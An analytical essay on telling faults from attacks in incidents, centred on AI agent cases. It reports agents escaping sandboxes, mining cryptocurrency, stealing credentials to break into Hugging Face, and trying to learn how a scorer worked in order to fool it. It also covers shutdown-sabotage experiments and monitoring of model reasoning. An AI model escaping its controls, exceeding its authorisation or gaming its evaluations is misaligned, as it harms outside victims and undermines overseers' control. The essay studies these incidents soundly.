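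Early one morning the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Something was trying to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident, suspecting either a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider.

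Suspecting an outsider was reasonable, because criminals often hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency, and training servers have the powerful processors that miners want. A wrong setting was a weaker explanation, because it could have let mining traffic out but would not have started the mining.

The violations kept happening at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall alert times with the training records and found that the strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs of those episodes, the researchers found the agent issuing the commands that had led to the traffic.

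### When a match in time means something

As with the Russian login in Illinois, a match in time is weak evidence if it could easily happen by chance. Suppose the firewall raised four separate alerts about one server. If the agent was running code there 5% of the time, all four alerts would fall within those periods by chance only about once in 160,000 times (0.05⁴). If the agent was running code there 95% of the time, all four would match by chance 81% of the time.

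The second case is a danger in this kind of training. Alibaba's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so some agent is running code at almost any moment. An investigator who searched all the sandboxes for an episode that overlapped with an alert would almost always find one.

The team's account does not include the number of alerts or episodes, but the team based its diagnosis on matching commands in the agent's log as well as on timing. An intruder might happen to be active at the same time as an agent, but would have no reason to put those commands there. The log entry at Alibaba recorded the act that had set off the alarm, whereas only a guess connected the login to the broken pump in Illinois.

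The agent had diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency and, in one case, had gone outside its sandbox to open a remote-access connection to an external address. *Let It Flow* reports that the task prompts did not ask for either action and the tasks did not require them, which rules out a researcher's careless instruction as the cause.

This evidence does not quite rule out an outsider. An attacker can hide instructions in a file that the agent reads, and the log would contain the same commands whether the agent followed those instructions or acted unprompted. The researchers knew about this technique, because they later built training examples with malicious instructions planted in code. But they do not mention checking the files from these episodes or say who controlled the outside address. One planted file is an unlikely explanation, because the behaviour was varied and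 appeared in several runs, but searching the files would still have been worthwhile.

The team had good evidence of which system had acted, but much less of what that system was trying to achieve. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent did these things as a step towards something else. But it is not obvious how mining cryptocurrency would help with a programming task, and the team quotes none of the agent's reasoning.

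### An intruder at Hugging Face

Alibaba's researchers could compare the firewall's records with the agent's because they had access to both. Hugging Face began with only the victim's half.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder reached some internal datasets, took several credentials and moved between groups of servers over a weekend. The company published the disclosure on Thursday 16 July, after detecting the intrusion earlier that week and reporting it to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

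Hugging Face was right that someone or something was using its systems without permission, that this was not a software bug, and that an AI agent had done the work. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The pace by itself is weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can run commands much faster. Stronger evidence was that the intruder's software appeared to be built on a framework for AI agents that do security research.

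None of this could show whether a person was directing the agent. If a criminal had given an agent one instruction and left it running over the weekend, it might have produced exactly the same traces as an agent that nobody had told to target Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried using commercial AI models to help them read the log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, in effect mistaking the investigators for attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

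That analysis did not identify the model behind the intrusion. Hugging Face suggested two possibilities, a commercial model whose user had got round its restrictions or a freely downloadable model that had none. In both cases, the likely culprit was an outsider using AI to hack. The company did not mention a third possibility, that an AI developer had lost control of its own test. The omission was reasonable because there was no well-known precedent. But when investigators haven't thought of an explanation, they in effect give it a probability of zero, and no clue can lead them to raise it.

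### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they found flaws that let them out of the test environment.

These are the main dates in OpenAI's technical report, published in August:

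| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloaded an internal server. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
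| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal accounts |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |
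| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The responders on 27 June correctly traced the activity to a source within their own company but misjudged it. An agent in a hacking test is expected to act like a hacker, so a network scan probably did not alarm them. They should have given much more weight to their finding that the agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other systems, which the test did not call for.

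The outage of 4 July gave OpenAI another chance. The responders rightly looked beyond the obvious fault, an overloaded server, and found the unauthorised access. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The tests then resumed with the same kind of agents, which had the same reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Another team at the company had seen such messages in late May.

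### Two stolen keys and a hostname

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff examined an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had been keeping files, and found credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because its intruder had taken them. Willison's summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), identifies this as the moment when OpenAI found out what its agents had done.

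Two unrelated intruders could hold the same Hugging Face credential, because people had carelessly left some in public, and the agents had used some of these. A long random key taken from inside Hugging Face's systems would be much better evidence of a single incident, since nobody could have guessed it. OpenAI's report does not specify which kind the two matching credentials were, and says only that the match made a single incident "possible".

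Hugging Face then said its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. These two additional pieces of evidence made coincidence an implausible explanation.

Hugging Face had this clue, the server name, in its own evidence, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it. Naming OpenAI as the source without help would still have been risky. Intruders often pass through one victim's computers on the way to the next, so the name of an OpenAI server could easily have meant that OpenAI was another victim. OpenAI itself feared roughly this on 17 July.

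### When did OpenAI know?

Reuters published a less flattering account before OpenAI released its report, and CTech carried it as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. The two companies did not discuss the incident until around 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify any.

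In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is compatible with the Reuters version, because OpenAI's own monitoring led it to the agents' activity on its network, but it needed Hugging Face's help to learn that this was the same incident. The inquiry of 17 July fits too, because OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim. Someone who read only the first statement could easily have thought that OpenAI had worked out everything by itself.

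*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current system for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so it was partly testing the monitor on a case already used to improve it. A fairer test would use the version that existed in June.

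### What the victim could not see

The table compares what Hugging Face reported on 16 July with what OpenAI's records later added:

| Question | Hugging Face on 16 July | After investigators read OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an intrusion? | Yes | Yes |
| Who carried it out? | An autonomous AI agent system | About 700 agents, which shared information on an improvised message board |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mostly an unreleased research model, with some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol |
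| Who was running it? | Unknown | OpenAI, in an internal test |
| What were its instructions? | Unknown | To solve ExploitGym tasks by exploiting one specified flaw in each target |

The figures for the agents and the account of their instructions come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation.

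Hugging Face had one good clue to the motive. According to its later timeline, the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. They would have been useful to somebody taking the test, but of little use to a thief looking for money. This clue would have narrowed the search to people running such tests, but there may be many of those, including criminals who want to know how good their model is.

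The company also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Much of its reconstruction depends on those logs. Most victims would not get such logs and would have to work from traces on their own servers.

### Answers, or clues about the scorer?

OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had been looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face likewise wrote in its timeline that the agent wanted to steal the solutions. OpenAI had contributed to that timeline, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

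Wijk and colleagues later read the agents' reasoning, with a lot of help from AI, and reached a slightly different conclusion. Each ExploitGym task ends with a "flag", a code that shows the agent has succeeded. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. They went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents had nothing to gain.

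The five datasets fit both motives, so Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from its evidence without seeing the agents' reasoning. OpenAI published its findings on the same day as the independent investigators, and still described looking up solutions online as "a primary driver". I give more weight to the investigators' explanation because it accounts for the agents that carried on for days after they had the flags.

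The investigators' evidence also has limits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, though the only alterations the investigators found were small tests.

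### Had the agents gone rogue?

The argument about intent began in the press within a day of OpenAI's announcement. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had not gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, although it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant that the model had acted far outside what OpenAI intended, not that it had malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

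Neither Woodward nor Hobbhahn thought the agents had set out to hurt Hugging Face, but they disagreed about whether an agent that reaches its goal by a forbidden route has done what it was asked.

The agents' instructions support Hobbhahn's view, though probably neither he nor Woodward had seen them by then. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw and told them that any other approach would fail. Woodward's description would fit an agent told to "get the flag by any means", but these agents had narrower instructions and spent a great deal of effort getting round them.

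At least some of the agents understood what was happening. In reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked key and called this "arguably unauthorized". Another saw what the rest were doing, judged it unethical and declined to join. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the technical timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's claim was narrower than Fortune's, since he was describing behaviour he could see in the logs, and he may well be right.

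One agent's case is harder to classify. It reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it stopped. Then another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A human employee who did this might be naive, or might be looking for an excuse. The published excerpt is too short to show which description fits the agent better, if either does.

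### The people who set up the test

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in *Unprecedented*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2026), that describing the agent as acting on its own draws some criticism away from OpenAI. People had decided to switch off the safeguards, and in his view the system followed the instructions in its prompt. In the same report, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that the agent had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

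Cools was wrong about the prompt for the same reason as Woodward, but his main point has become stronger. When he spoke, the public knew that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, but not that staff had let the test continue after the alert in June, or that OpenAI had resumed testing two days after finding an administrator-level break-in. Those were human decisions, and different ones might have prevented the intrusion.

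But Cools and Shea-Blymyer were largely answering different questions. Shea-Blymyer addressed who chose the target and planned the steps, and the evidence on that question points to the agents. Cools addressed who should be held responsible. OpenAI can be fully responsible for an intrusion that none of its staff wanted, just as a company is responsible when its badly maintained tank leaks into a river.

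The intrusion can be classed as a fault or an attack, depending on whose intent is considered. For OpenAI's staff it was a fault, because none of them intended it. But the agents used stolen credentials to get into systems they had no permission to use, and some of them recorded that they lacked permission. If AI agents can act deliberately, these did, and the intrusion was an attack.

Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the internet much faster than the student who wrote it, Robert Morris, had intended. A court convicted Morris under the same law. The comparison is imperfect, because Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI was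 trying to keep its agents off the internet. A prosecutor would need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and intended. The agents' reasoning would be little help with that, but the records of the staff who handled the alerts in June and July would be much more useful.

### "Misaligned" as a diagnosis

By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, meaning that the agents had pursued aims OpenAI did not want. It attributed this to four patterns: the agents cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

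OpenAI supported the second pattern by reporting that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If agents had picked tasks to discuss at random, the share would have been about 22%. Being stuck was therefore closely linked to joining the discussion, although hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

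OpenAI used the same label for a later case. On 7 September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that an OpenAI agent had taken over a forum on a German wiki and that the company had called the incident a "misalignment". The label is a claim about the agent's aims. The wiki's administrators could have seen the unwanted posts, but they would have needed OpenAI's records to check that claim.

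## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main incidents by date, with the time from the first explanation to the correction. For Natanz, the time runs from the earliest known version of Stuxnet.

| Incident | First explanation | Best-supported explanation | Time to correction | Evidence that settled it | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Installation faults | Attack by the contractor's former supervisor | About 7 weeks | Messages that kept using a station's old number | An employee of the contractor |
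| Natanz, 2007–10 | Bad machines or human error | Attack | Up to 3 years | The malicious code | Antivirus companies and other outside analysts |
| Illinois, 2011 | Attack from Russia | Harmless login, with the pump failure unexplained | 13 days | The contractor's account and the plant's logs | The contractor, ICS-CERT and the FBI |
| Petro Rabigh, 2017 | Mechanical fault | Attack | About 2 months | Malware on an engineering workstation | Outside investigators |
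| Oldsmar, 2021 | Attack | Probably an authorised user's mistake | 25 months | Nothing conclusive | The former city manager and the FBI |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Attack, in the view of some customers | Faulty update | 40 minutes in Maryland, about 4 hours for the public | The change record and crash files | CrowdStrike |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Left open | Fault | 50 days | Voltage records and a search of companies' computers | A government committee and a European panel |
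| Alibaba, reported 2025 | Wrong setting or outside intruder | The company's own AI agent | Not published | Commands in the agent's log | The research team |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Attack | Oversized file | At most 2 hours | Errors in one module, then recovery with an older file | Cloudflare's engineers |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Attack by an unknown user of AI | OpenAI's agents, escaped from a test | 5 days | Matching credentials and a server name | Both companies |
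| FAA, 2026 | Possible foreign attack | Bad router installation | Under a day | A router installation under way where the flood began | L3Harris and the FAA |

Five of the eleven incidents were false alarms, if Oldsmar counts as one, and three were missed attacks. Officials in Spain kept open the possibilities of both an accident and an attack. In the two AI cases, the hard part was finding out who or what was responsible. The table omits the other outages of November 2026 because the owners of the affected systems published too little to fill in the evidence column.

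### Does the change record expose faults fastest?

Records of recent changes helped investigators find the cause quickly at CrowdStrike and the FAA, where the failure began soon after one obvious change. Alibaba's training records helped in a similar way. Cloudflare's engineers took longer because the right entry looked irrelevant. In Illinois, nobody has reported a change that would explain the broken pump. At Oldsmar, the disputed change was the incident itself, and shared passwords made it hard to establish who was responsible. The Spanish investigators needed weeks of engineering work to explain rising voltage across a whole grid.

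Change records were little help with the attacks. Maroochy's engineers knew the control system was new, which led them to mistake the attack for a fault. Stuxnet hid its changes from the software engineers would have used to look for them. The intruders at Petro Rabigh and Hugging Face had no reason to log their changes.

An organisation that makes frequent changes can also find a recent one to blame for almost any failure. CrowdStrike released about 11 updates a day in 2024. If they were evenly spaced, a computer that failed at a random moment would have about an 8% chance of having received an update in the previous ten minutes, and about a 92% chance of having received one in the previous two hours. An update minutes before a failure is therefore useful evidence that the update caused it, but an update hours before is nearly worthless as evidence unless the failures also follow the update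 from machine to machine, as they did on 19 July.

### Should a failure that returns after repair prompt a search for an attacker?

This would have worked at Maroochy and, though rather late, at Petro Rabigh. It would also have helped OpenAI. OpenAI's responders blocked the agents' route in early July, but the next tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The rule doesn't help when a failure happens only once, as in Illinois, at Oldsmar, in the Iberian blackout and at the FAA. It also doesn't apply to CrowdStrike, Cloudflare or Alibaba, where the trouble recurred while its cause was still in place. At Natanz, the rule would have required a search almost every day, because replacement centrifuges broke regularly even without an attacker.

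Engineers may also have a more natural explanation for repeated failure than an attack. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes Fast16, a malicious program from 2005 that interfered with computer simulations of nuclear explosions, most likely in Iran. As a simulated explosion neared the point of a runaway chain reaction, the program replaced the true figures with lower ones, so that the design seemed to have failed. The physicist David Albright thinks a change of 1% to 5% would have been enough and would not have looked odd.

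Researchers at the security company Symantec noticed that Fast16's makers had added support for different versions of the simulation software out of sequence. They suspect the engineers using it blamed the software and kept switching versions, hoping for better results. If so, the problem persisted after several attempted fixes, but the engineers could still conclude that they had got the physics wrong.

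### Are independent readings worth more?

*On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) tested a statistical monitor for industrial processes. When the monitor used only the controller's readings, it detected both forged data and ordinary disturbances, but its diagnoses were too similar to tell them apart. When it also used measurements from the process itself, the two could be distinguished. Denial-of-service attacks took longer to detect, and their diagnosis was less clear.

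Checking a second source of evidence also helped in most of the real incidents. Maroochy's investigator used a separate log of radio traffic, and the team at Petro Rabigh looked beyond the controller to the workstation. Alibaba's firewall recorded traffic independently of the agent, and Hugging Face could compare its evidence with OpenAI's. A Microsoft analysis supported CrowdStrike's account of the crash. The Iberian inquiries had data from many companies, and FAA staff joined L3Harris's laboratory examination. In Illinois, the log didn't show the reason for a login, but the contractor explained it in a conversation. At Natanz, the sound of the rotors could have served as a check, but apparently nobody used it. At Oldsmar, the public has seen no independent recording of the operator's screen.

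Cloudflare is the exception because the failure of its separately hosted status page misled the engineers. A reading from an independent system can still be wrong or unrelated to the incident.

Some readings are also less independent than they look. Fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a simulation on a second machine would have got the same false result. An attacker may be able to tamper with the second source. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) combines computer logs with physical measurements, and includes a scenario designed to defeat its own method, in which the true cause is a fault but an attacker slightly alters one value in a network message, so the analysis matches the wrong pattern.

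### Who holds the decisive records?

In five of the eleven incidents, people outside the organisation that suffered the failure held most of the decisive records or knowledge. CrowdStrike knew what had caused its customers' crashes, L3Harris ran the FAA's network, OpenAI had the agents' records, a contractor could explain the Illinois login, and antivirus companies had copies of Stuxnet.

Cloudflare, Alibaba and Petro Rabigh each held their own evidence, but Petro Rabigh needed outsiders to find it. E&E News reports that Saudi Aramco was not responsible for the plant's security, but that its 37.5% stake and close management ties made a quick response possible. A plant without such a shareholder might have waited longer for help. In the other three cases, Maroochy's contractor collected the evidence on the council's own network, many companies held parts of the Iberian record, and the authorities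 have not released most of the Oldsmar evidence.

"Often" is therefore more accurate than "usually". The practical difficulty is that whoever holds the records decides what to release. CyberScoop's account of the Petro Rabigh investigation describes the conflict that arises when private companies control an inquiry that matters greatly to governments. An organisation can reduce this problem by securing a contractual right to the relevant logs before anything fails.

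### Why missed attacks lasted longer

Four of the five false alarms ended within two weeks, three of them within a day. At 4:53 p.m. on 13 November, 83 minutes after the FAA stopped departures, *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) relayed a CNN report that law enforcement officials had preliminary indications that the cause was not a cyberattack. The three missed attacks lasted from seven weeks to about three years.

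One reason is that a bug is not designed to avoid detection. CrowdStrike's file stayed on the disk, and Cloudflare's kept arriving every five minutes. A saboteur, by contrast, can falsify readings, delete traces or limit the damage. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that the valve version of Stuxnet attacked six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

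Concealment only partly explains why attacks were mistaken for faults, since the first investigations at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh were also too narrow. People who mistake an accident for an attack call in investigators, who may then find the bug, but those who mistake an attack for a fault make a repair and close the case, which ends the search for evidence.

The Oldsmar case took 25 months to resolve, even though there was probably no attacker. The operator had corrected the setting at once, so there was no continuing failure to diagnose. Officials had already publicly blamed a hacker, and the open criminal case kept the records private. A false alarm can last as long as a missed attack if nobody needs to know the cause to get a system running again.

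The gap in the table is probably exaggerated. An attack that engineers mistake for a fault for an hour, until a ransom note appears, doesn't become famous as a missed attack. Stuxnet's time also starts with the attackers' first known activity, while the time for a false alarm starts when somebody notices a failure. Still, Spring and Illari cite a 2015 Verizon report as evidence that organisations usually detect breaches months after they happen.

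### What each party stood to gain

CrowdStrike had a motive to deny an attack, but its denial was correct. Cloudflare also had reason to prefer a bug to an attack as the explanation, but it published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes the same day. Schneider Electric's interests at Petro Rabigh were less clear, because neither a faulty safety controller nor a hacked one is good for sales. The processor passed its tests, which was the best result for the company, but the attack continued.

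A contractor can gain from blaming an attacker if the alternative explanation is its own bad work. Hunter Watertech was in that position at Maroochy, yet it spent weeks looking for its own errors. L3Harris did not blame an attacker either. According to Hanson, it first said that it took the disruption seriously and had finished more than 70% of the move from copper to fibre. It did not name an incompatibility between routers until just before congressional hearings, and that explanation puts part of the blame on a manufacturer.

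Governments can have incentives to call an incident an attack and incentives to call it an accident. The Oldsmar announcement helped officials ask for money, but a foreign attack on air traffic control would have put the administration under pressure to retaliate. A fault in old equipment was more convenient, since Duffy wanted $50 billion on top of the $12.5 billion that The Straits Times reports Congress had approved in 2025. The FAA blamed its legacy network and not its modernisation work, although the trouble began while L3Harris was installing a new router. Ma quotes Duffy asking the next day whether the cause was incompetence at L3Harris or a faulty router. He didn't mention the explanation Bedford gave 17 days later, a design flaw that the FAA had also missed.

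An attack can excuse a victim's failure, but it also reveals weak defences. Oldsmar's officials could praise an operator for catching a hacker, which was better for them than admitting that he might have mistyped a number. Iran's officials instead minimised Stuxnet's damage. Hugging Face had little to gain from announcing a break-in, and its announcement was correct.

Access to the records was a better guide than self-interest to whether a party's claim of fault or attack was accurate. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, the FAA and Spain's grid operator all had reasons to distort the truth, but their first public statements on whether there had been an attack have held up. The Illinois intelligence center and the Florida sheriff had less at stake, yet they announced attacks that nobody could confirm. Self-interest had more influence on which fault each party emphasised. The sample is small, and a company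 that successfully concealed an attack would count as truthful here.

### The attacks that nobody has found

A table like this can include only solved or nearly solved cases. It leaves out any attack still recorded in a maintenance file as a fault, such as a worn bearing. All three initially missed attacks were discovered because the attackers kept going or made mistakes. Boden kept transmitting, the Petro Rabigh attackers caused a second shutdown, and Stuxnet spread to computers that then kept restarting.

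The second rule looks better than it is because investigators are more likely to know about attacks that recurred. If a saboteur stops after the first repair, the failure doesn't return and the repair seems to have worked. The times to correction are also biased, because the longest-running deceptions may not have ended yet.

Until recently, no such table would have included Fast16. Its code is dated 30 August 2005. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal in October 2017, and a researcher at the security company SentinelOne found it there in 2019, after noticing its name in a leaked American intelligence tool. He and a colleague tried for years to work out its purpose and succeeded in 2026 with the help of AI. Zetter Zero Day reports that nobody knows whether the victims ever discovered it.

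Investigators can't estimate the number of hidden attacks from the known ones unless they know how often they find attacks. Three known cases would imply about 30 attacks in total if investigators find one in ten, and about 300 if they find one in a hundred. Secrecy makes this rate harder to learn. Spring and Illari judged it impossible to assess selection bias, or even outright deception, in incident responders' first-hand accounts because confidentiality agreements are so common.

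Independent reviews could help, but the existing ones start from incidents that people already recognise as security problems. A 2021 executive order set up the US Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate complex cybersecurity failures (DFRLab, *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). The board produced three reports before the Trump administration disbanded it. They covered a software vulnerability, a hacking group and a breach at Microsoft, and none was about sabotage that engineers had mistaken for a fault.

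Australia appointed a similar board in May 2026. Unlike the American one, it can compel organisations to provide information, according to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US*. The same article reports that the European Union had not yet used its own review power. *The Cyber Incident Review Board*, from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, says that the Australian board reviews significant cyber security incidents after the response has ended and does not determine who was responsible. The affected organisation can refer an incident to the board, but it would have no reason to refer one it had attributed to a broken valve.

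The missing institution is closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whatever the cause. Harvard's Belfer Center examined that model in a report that predates Australia's board, and found that cybersecurity had no authoritative, independent investigations aimed at learning lessons. The Shostack + Friends Blog lists the report's main findings, including that in-house investigations are no substitute for independent ones and that companies are unlikely to cooperate fully if participation is voluntary. Both findings fit the Petro Rabigh case, where outside investigators found what the June inquiry had missed.

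No published study seems to have rechecked a random sample of closed faults for signs of attack. Such a study would be feasible if plants kept disk and memory copies from failures they could not explain. Once analysts knew what to look for, they identified both Fast16 and the valve version of Stuxnet in files that had been in VirusTotal for years. Most of the stored failures would surely be ordinary faults, and presuming otherwise would be a mistake. After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch, which hindered their work without further effort from the attackers.

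## How far these methods carry over to intent in AI incidents

Two stolen keys and a server name were enough to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. A good account of why the agents did it took another five weeks to publish, and it relied on a kind of evidence that pumps and centrifuges don't produce.

Telling an accident from an attack is also more complicated when an AI agent is involved, because up to four parties could have intended the harm: an outsider who may have hijacked the agent, the user who gave it a task, the developer who trained it, and the model itself. Possibly none of them did.

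### Four possible findings

Investigators can reach four kinds of finding. A bug means software failed or the model made a plain mistake, and nobody intended the harm. Misuse means a person used the model to do harm. A badly given instruction means a well-meaning person left out a limit or gave the model conflicting orders. Misalignment means the model pursued an aim its developer and user did not want.

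The line between a mistake and misalignment is the hardest to draw. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such cases, classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent and carried on, and as a mistake if the system did harm without realising.

An AI incident can involve a bug, poor instructions and misaligned behavior at the same time. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems the models could attack. After studying three of the incidents in depth, Anthropic still concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way.

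### Ranking explanations by the evidence against them

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, described a method for choosing among explanations, called "analysis of competing hypotheses", in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst using it first lists every reasonable explanation, then draws a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and judges how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. An item that fits all of them equally well gets no weight, however striking it looks. The analyst then ranks the explanations by how much evidence counts against each one, and checks whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong or forged.

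Heuer's method was meant to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it, because the same evidence often supports other explanations just as well. The method seems to be rare in AI investigations. *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an AI Investigations inventory last reviewed in June 2026, lists frameworks for reporting incidents and analysing their causes, but none for investigating behaviour that looks intentional.

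This table applies the method to the Hugging Face break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Misuse by a criminal | Bug or mistake | Badly given instruction | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent carried out thousands of actions | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 16 July | It stole credentials and moved between groups of servers | Fits | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
| 16 July | Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
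| 21 July | OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test | Strongly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 26 August | The agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw | Strongly against | Weakly against | Strongly against | Fits |
| 26 August | Some agents wrote that they lacked permission | Fits | Strongly against | Weakly against | Fits |

As of 16 July, nothing in the table separated the explanations well. One might expect a criminal with access to Hugging Face's servers to plant malware in something the public downloads, but a thief or a spy would have had no need to. The company also described some of the intruder's activity as decoys, which, if accurate, would be evidence against a mistake. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents' plans to falsify their records were meant to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people, so some of the apparent decoys may have been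 failed experiments.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July almost ruled out a criminal as the cause of the incident, but it did much less to rule out poor instructions. OpenAI described the test as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so a reader could reasonably have supposed that the agents' instructions were broad enough to cover what they did. That explanation became hard to defend only in August, when Wijk's team reported how narrow the instructions were.

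A researcher told the team that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may therefore have treated one another's messages as instructions. If so, the way OpenAI trained them caused part of the problem. The team had no mandate to investigate this.

The table benefits from hindsight, since Hugging Face did not publicly consider a runaway test in July. Heuer's method also does not account for base rates, so it works better alongside Bayes' rule than instead of it. Suppose an investigator initially put the odds of a runaway test at 1 to 99. If the matching credentials and server name were 1,000 times more likely with a runaway test than without one, finding them would raise the odds to about 10 to 1.

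### Running the model again

A developer can often come close to testing what caused a model's action by running the model again from the same point with one thing changed. There was no comparable way to find out whether Vitek Boden would still have attacked the pumps in Queensland without his grievance.

In the best-known example, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and some other models would sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, starting with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro.

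In each episode, the model used a command to request maths problems one at a time, and had to submit all its answers at the end. Along with the third problem came a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model made that request, it would lose its chance to submit. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made the request immediately. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

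| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

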